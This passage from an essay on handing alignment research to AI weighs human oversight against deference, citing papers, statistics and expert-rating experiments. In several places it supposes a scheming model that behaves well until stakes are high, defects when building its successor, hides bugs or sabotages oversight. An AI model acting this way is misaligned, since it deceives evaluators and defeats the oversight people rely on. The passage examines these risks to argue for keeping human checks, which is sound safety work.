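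More research does not necessarily solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, but that all depend on the same unproven assumption about how AI systems work. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper would be reassuring 80 percent of the time if the system were safe and 40 percent if it were scheming. Starting from even odds, ten reassuring papers would leave about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers would be as likely to be reassuring about a scheming system as about a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11.

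### Models that might mislead

Estimating a model's reliability from its track record assumes that its errors are unintentional. If a model completes 300 tasks without a serious failure, the usual calculation puts its failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This calculation assumes that the next task is like the previous 300. A deceptive model can violate that assumption by behaving well until the stakes are high enough.

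One participant in a discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines a model that plans to complete six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor. Until then, its record would be identical to an honest model's, so neither the record nor any weights or confidence thresholds that researchers fit to it could distinguish the two models.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect could not have invented it. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. An employer's checks might catch accidental bugs in a program but miss ones an employee hid on purpose, in which case evidence about the employee's intentions matters as much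 as the quality of the code.

Human experts can mislead too, but Jain and colleagues argue that society has much more experience deciding when to trust people, and guarding important decisions against dishonest ones, than it does with AI. This is a reason to keep a human check even where the human is less accurate, provided the human can follow the work well enough to notice deception.

### What proposals for handing over the work require

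*Safety Cases* (2024) considers letting AI advisors judge whether other AI systems are safe. The advisors would have to be at least as reliable as the human decision-makers, and trustworthy enough to give judgments of that quality consistently. The reliability requirement is close to a superiority standard, except that matching the humans is enough. Trustworthiness is a separate requirement from accuracy. The paper expects competence to be easy to verify by observing the advisors' behaviour. That seems too optimistic for tasks that are hard to supervise, because observers may misjudge the work.

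Redwood Research's post also measures AIs against top human experts. It favours handing over to AIs at what it calls the indifference point, when developers' best guess is that doing so is better than the alternatives. This comparison covers the whole situation, including the danger of waiting while other developers advance, so handing over at that point could still be extremely risky. Before full deference, the post would let people keep the tasks that AIs do badly, such as strategy, which amounts to deferring case by case. It would eventually drop human work because people would be too slow to compete, a reason that could hold even if experts could still improve the results.

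The post assumes that developers have already used other methods to rule out scheming, since its behavioural tests could otherwise be badly misleading. Its argument depends heavily on this assumption, and the post leaves open how to decide whether to defer when developers are only fairly sure that a model is honest.

Carlsmith separates the two questions most clearly. His term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) means an AI that can safely do alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. A "hand-off" happens only when people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Having an alignment MVP does not imply a hand-off, and in principle human supervision could still complement clearly superhuman AI researchers by improving their work. How large a role people should have would then depend on how much safety they add and how much they slow the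 work.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about research that experiments or formal proofs can check than about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that progress in AI capabilities can be measured objectively, such as by revenue, while alignment ultimately depends on human judgment that may be faulty. If so, alignment research might never be as easy to automate as capabilities research, regardless of effort.

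Jain and colleagues explicitly make complementarity the goal of human oversight. They give three reasons to expect people to remain useful: people may keep some abilities that AI lacks, they are the authority on their own values, and AI systems might try to sabotage the process. The argument from values is strong for questions about what people want, but it does not apply to predicting an experiment's result, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

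Bowkis and colleagues respond to plans, modelled partly on Carlsmith's, that would give AIs the main responsibility for research once they outperform humans at all relevant alignment tasks. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI is scheming. They propose requiring the final risk estimate to be both low and well calibrated. This standard differs in kind from superiority and complementarity, which compare judges with one another. If all the available judges are poor, even the best judge or combination of judges may be too unreliable to justify releasing a system.

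Researchers need substitute tasks with known answers to measure performance. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AIs research problems that people solved after the AIs' training data ended, or having non-experts supervise work that experts can check. They also propose giving solved research problems to non-experts with AI help, in teams organised in different ways. Such experiments could show which teams outperform both the people alone and the AI alone on the substitute tasks. The results might not carry over to open alignment questions, because problems that people have already solved are probably easier to check. Researchers would also learn little from these experiments about a model that behaves differently when the stakes are real.

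### Whether complementarity is only temporary

A supporter of superiority could reply that keeping experts until they stop helping only delays full deference, because experts will have fewer errors to correct as models improve.

How soon this happens depends on where the expert's extra information comes from. The radiologists and the algorithms had the same X-rays, so the radiologists must have detected something in the images that the algorithms missed. A better algorithm could learn to detect it too. But a doctor who has examined the patient has information that is not in the X-ray. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* gives reason to think that "no learning algorithm, no matter how sophisticated" can make experts unnecessary when they have information that the training data leave out. Unpublished knowledge of an experiment gives a scientist a similar advantage.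 A more capable model would not remove it, but giving the model the laboratory's notes might.

Human accuracy can also change with practice, and individual raters improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent when Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised people. Dividing the sentences between the raters and the AI according to the AI's confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3 percent, but the best way to help the raters had changed. Earlier, this split had reached 91.3 percent when raters saw the AI's search results and quotations without its verdict. Showing practised raters the same material made no significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the earlier 91.3 percent, because that round was open to people who had taken part before.

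Retesting after a relevant change is therefore more useful than retesting on a fixed timetable. Relevant changes include a new version of the model, a new type of question, a different group of experts and a new way of showing them the model's answers. A laboratory that stores its experts' original judgments can test a new model on old cases in a day without consulting the experts again, provided the outcomes of those cases became known after the new model's training data ended.

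It is hard to find enough such cases. In the example where 8 of 12 overrides were right, a study would need about 70 overrides to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they were right more often than wrong. With 12 overrides per 100 questions, that takes about 570 questions with known answers. Few fields of science produce that many comparable results before the next model is released. A practical compromise is to keep sending experts a random sample of cases, without showing them the model's answers, and to pool the results over several versions of the model. The laboratory should continue this sampling after it starts deferring, because otherwise nobody would notice if the model did worse on a new type of question.

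A study that finds no significant benefit from experts would not prove that complementarity had ended, because the study might have been too small to detect the benefit. The evidence would have to show that even the largest plausible benefit is worth less than the experts' time. In the example where experts make 30 judgments per 100 questions at $50 each and an error costs $1,000, that benefit would have to be below 1.5 net corrections per 100 questions. A large study could establish this. If an error cost $100,000, the limit would be 15 net corrections per 100,000 questions, and hardly any study could show that the benefit was smaller than that.

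The more harm an error could do, the harder it is to show that experts have become unnecessary. No accuracy test is likely to show this for alignment, where an error could be catastrophic and the answers are often unknown. A developer might still stop relying on human judgment because it is too slow or because people can no longer follow the work, but neither reason would show that the experts had nothing left to add.
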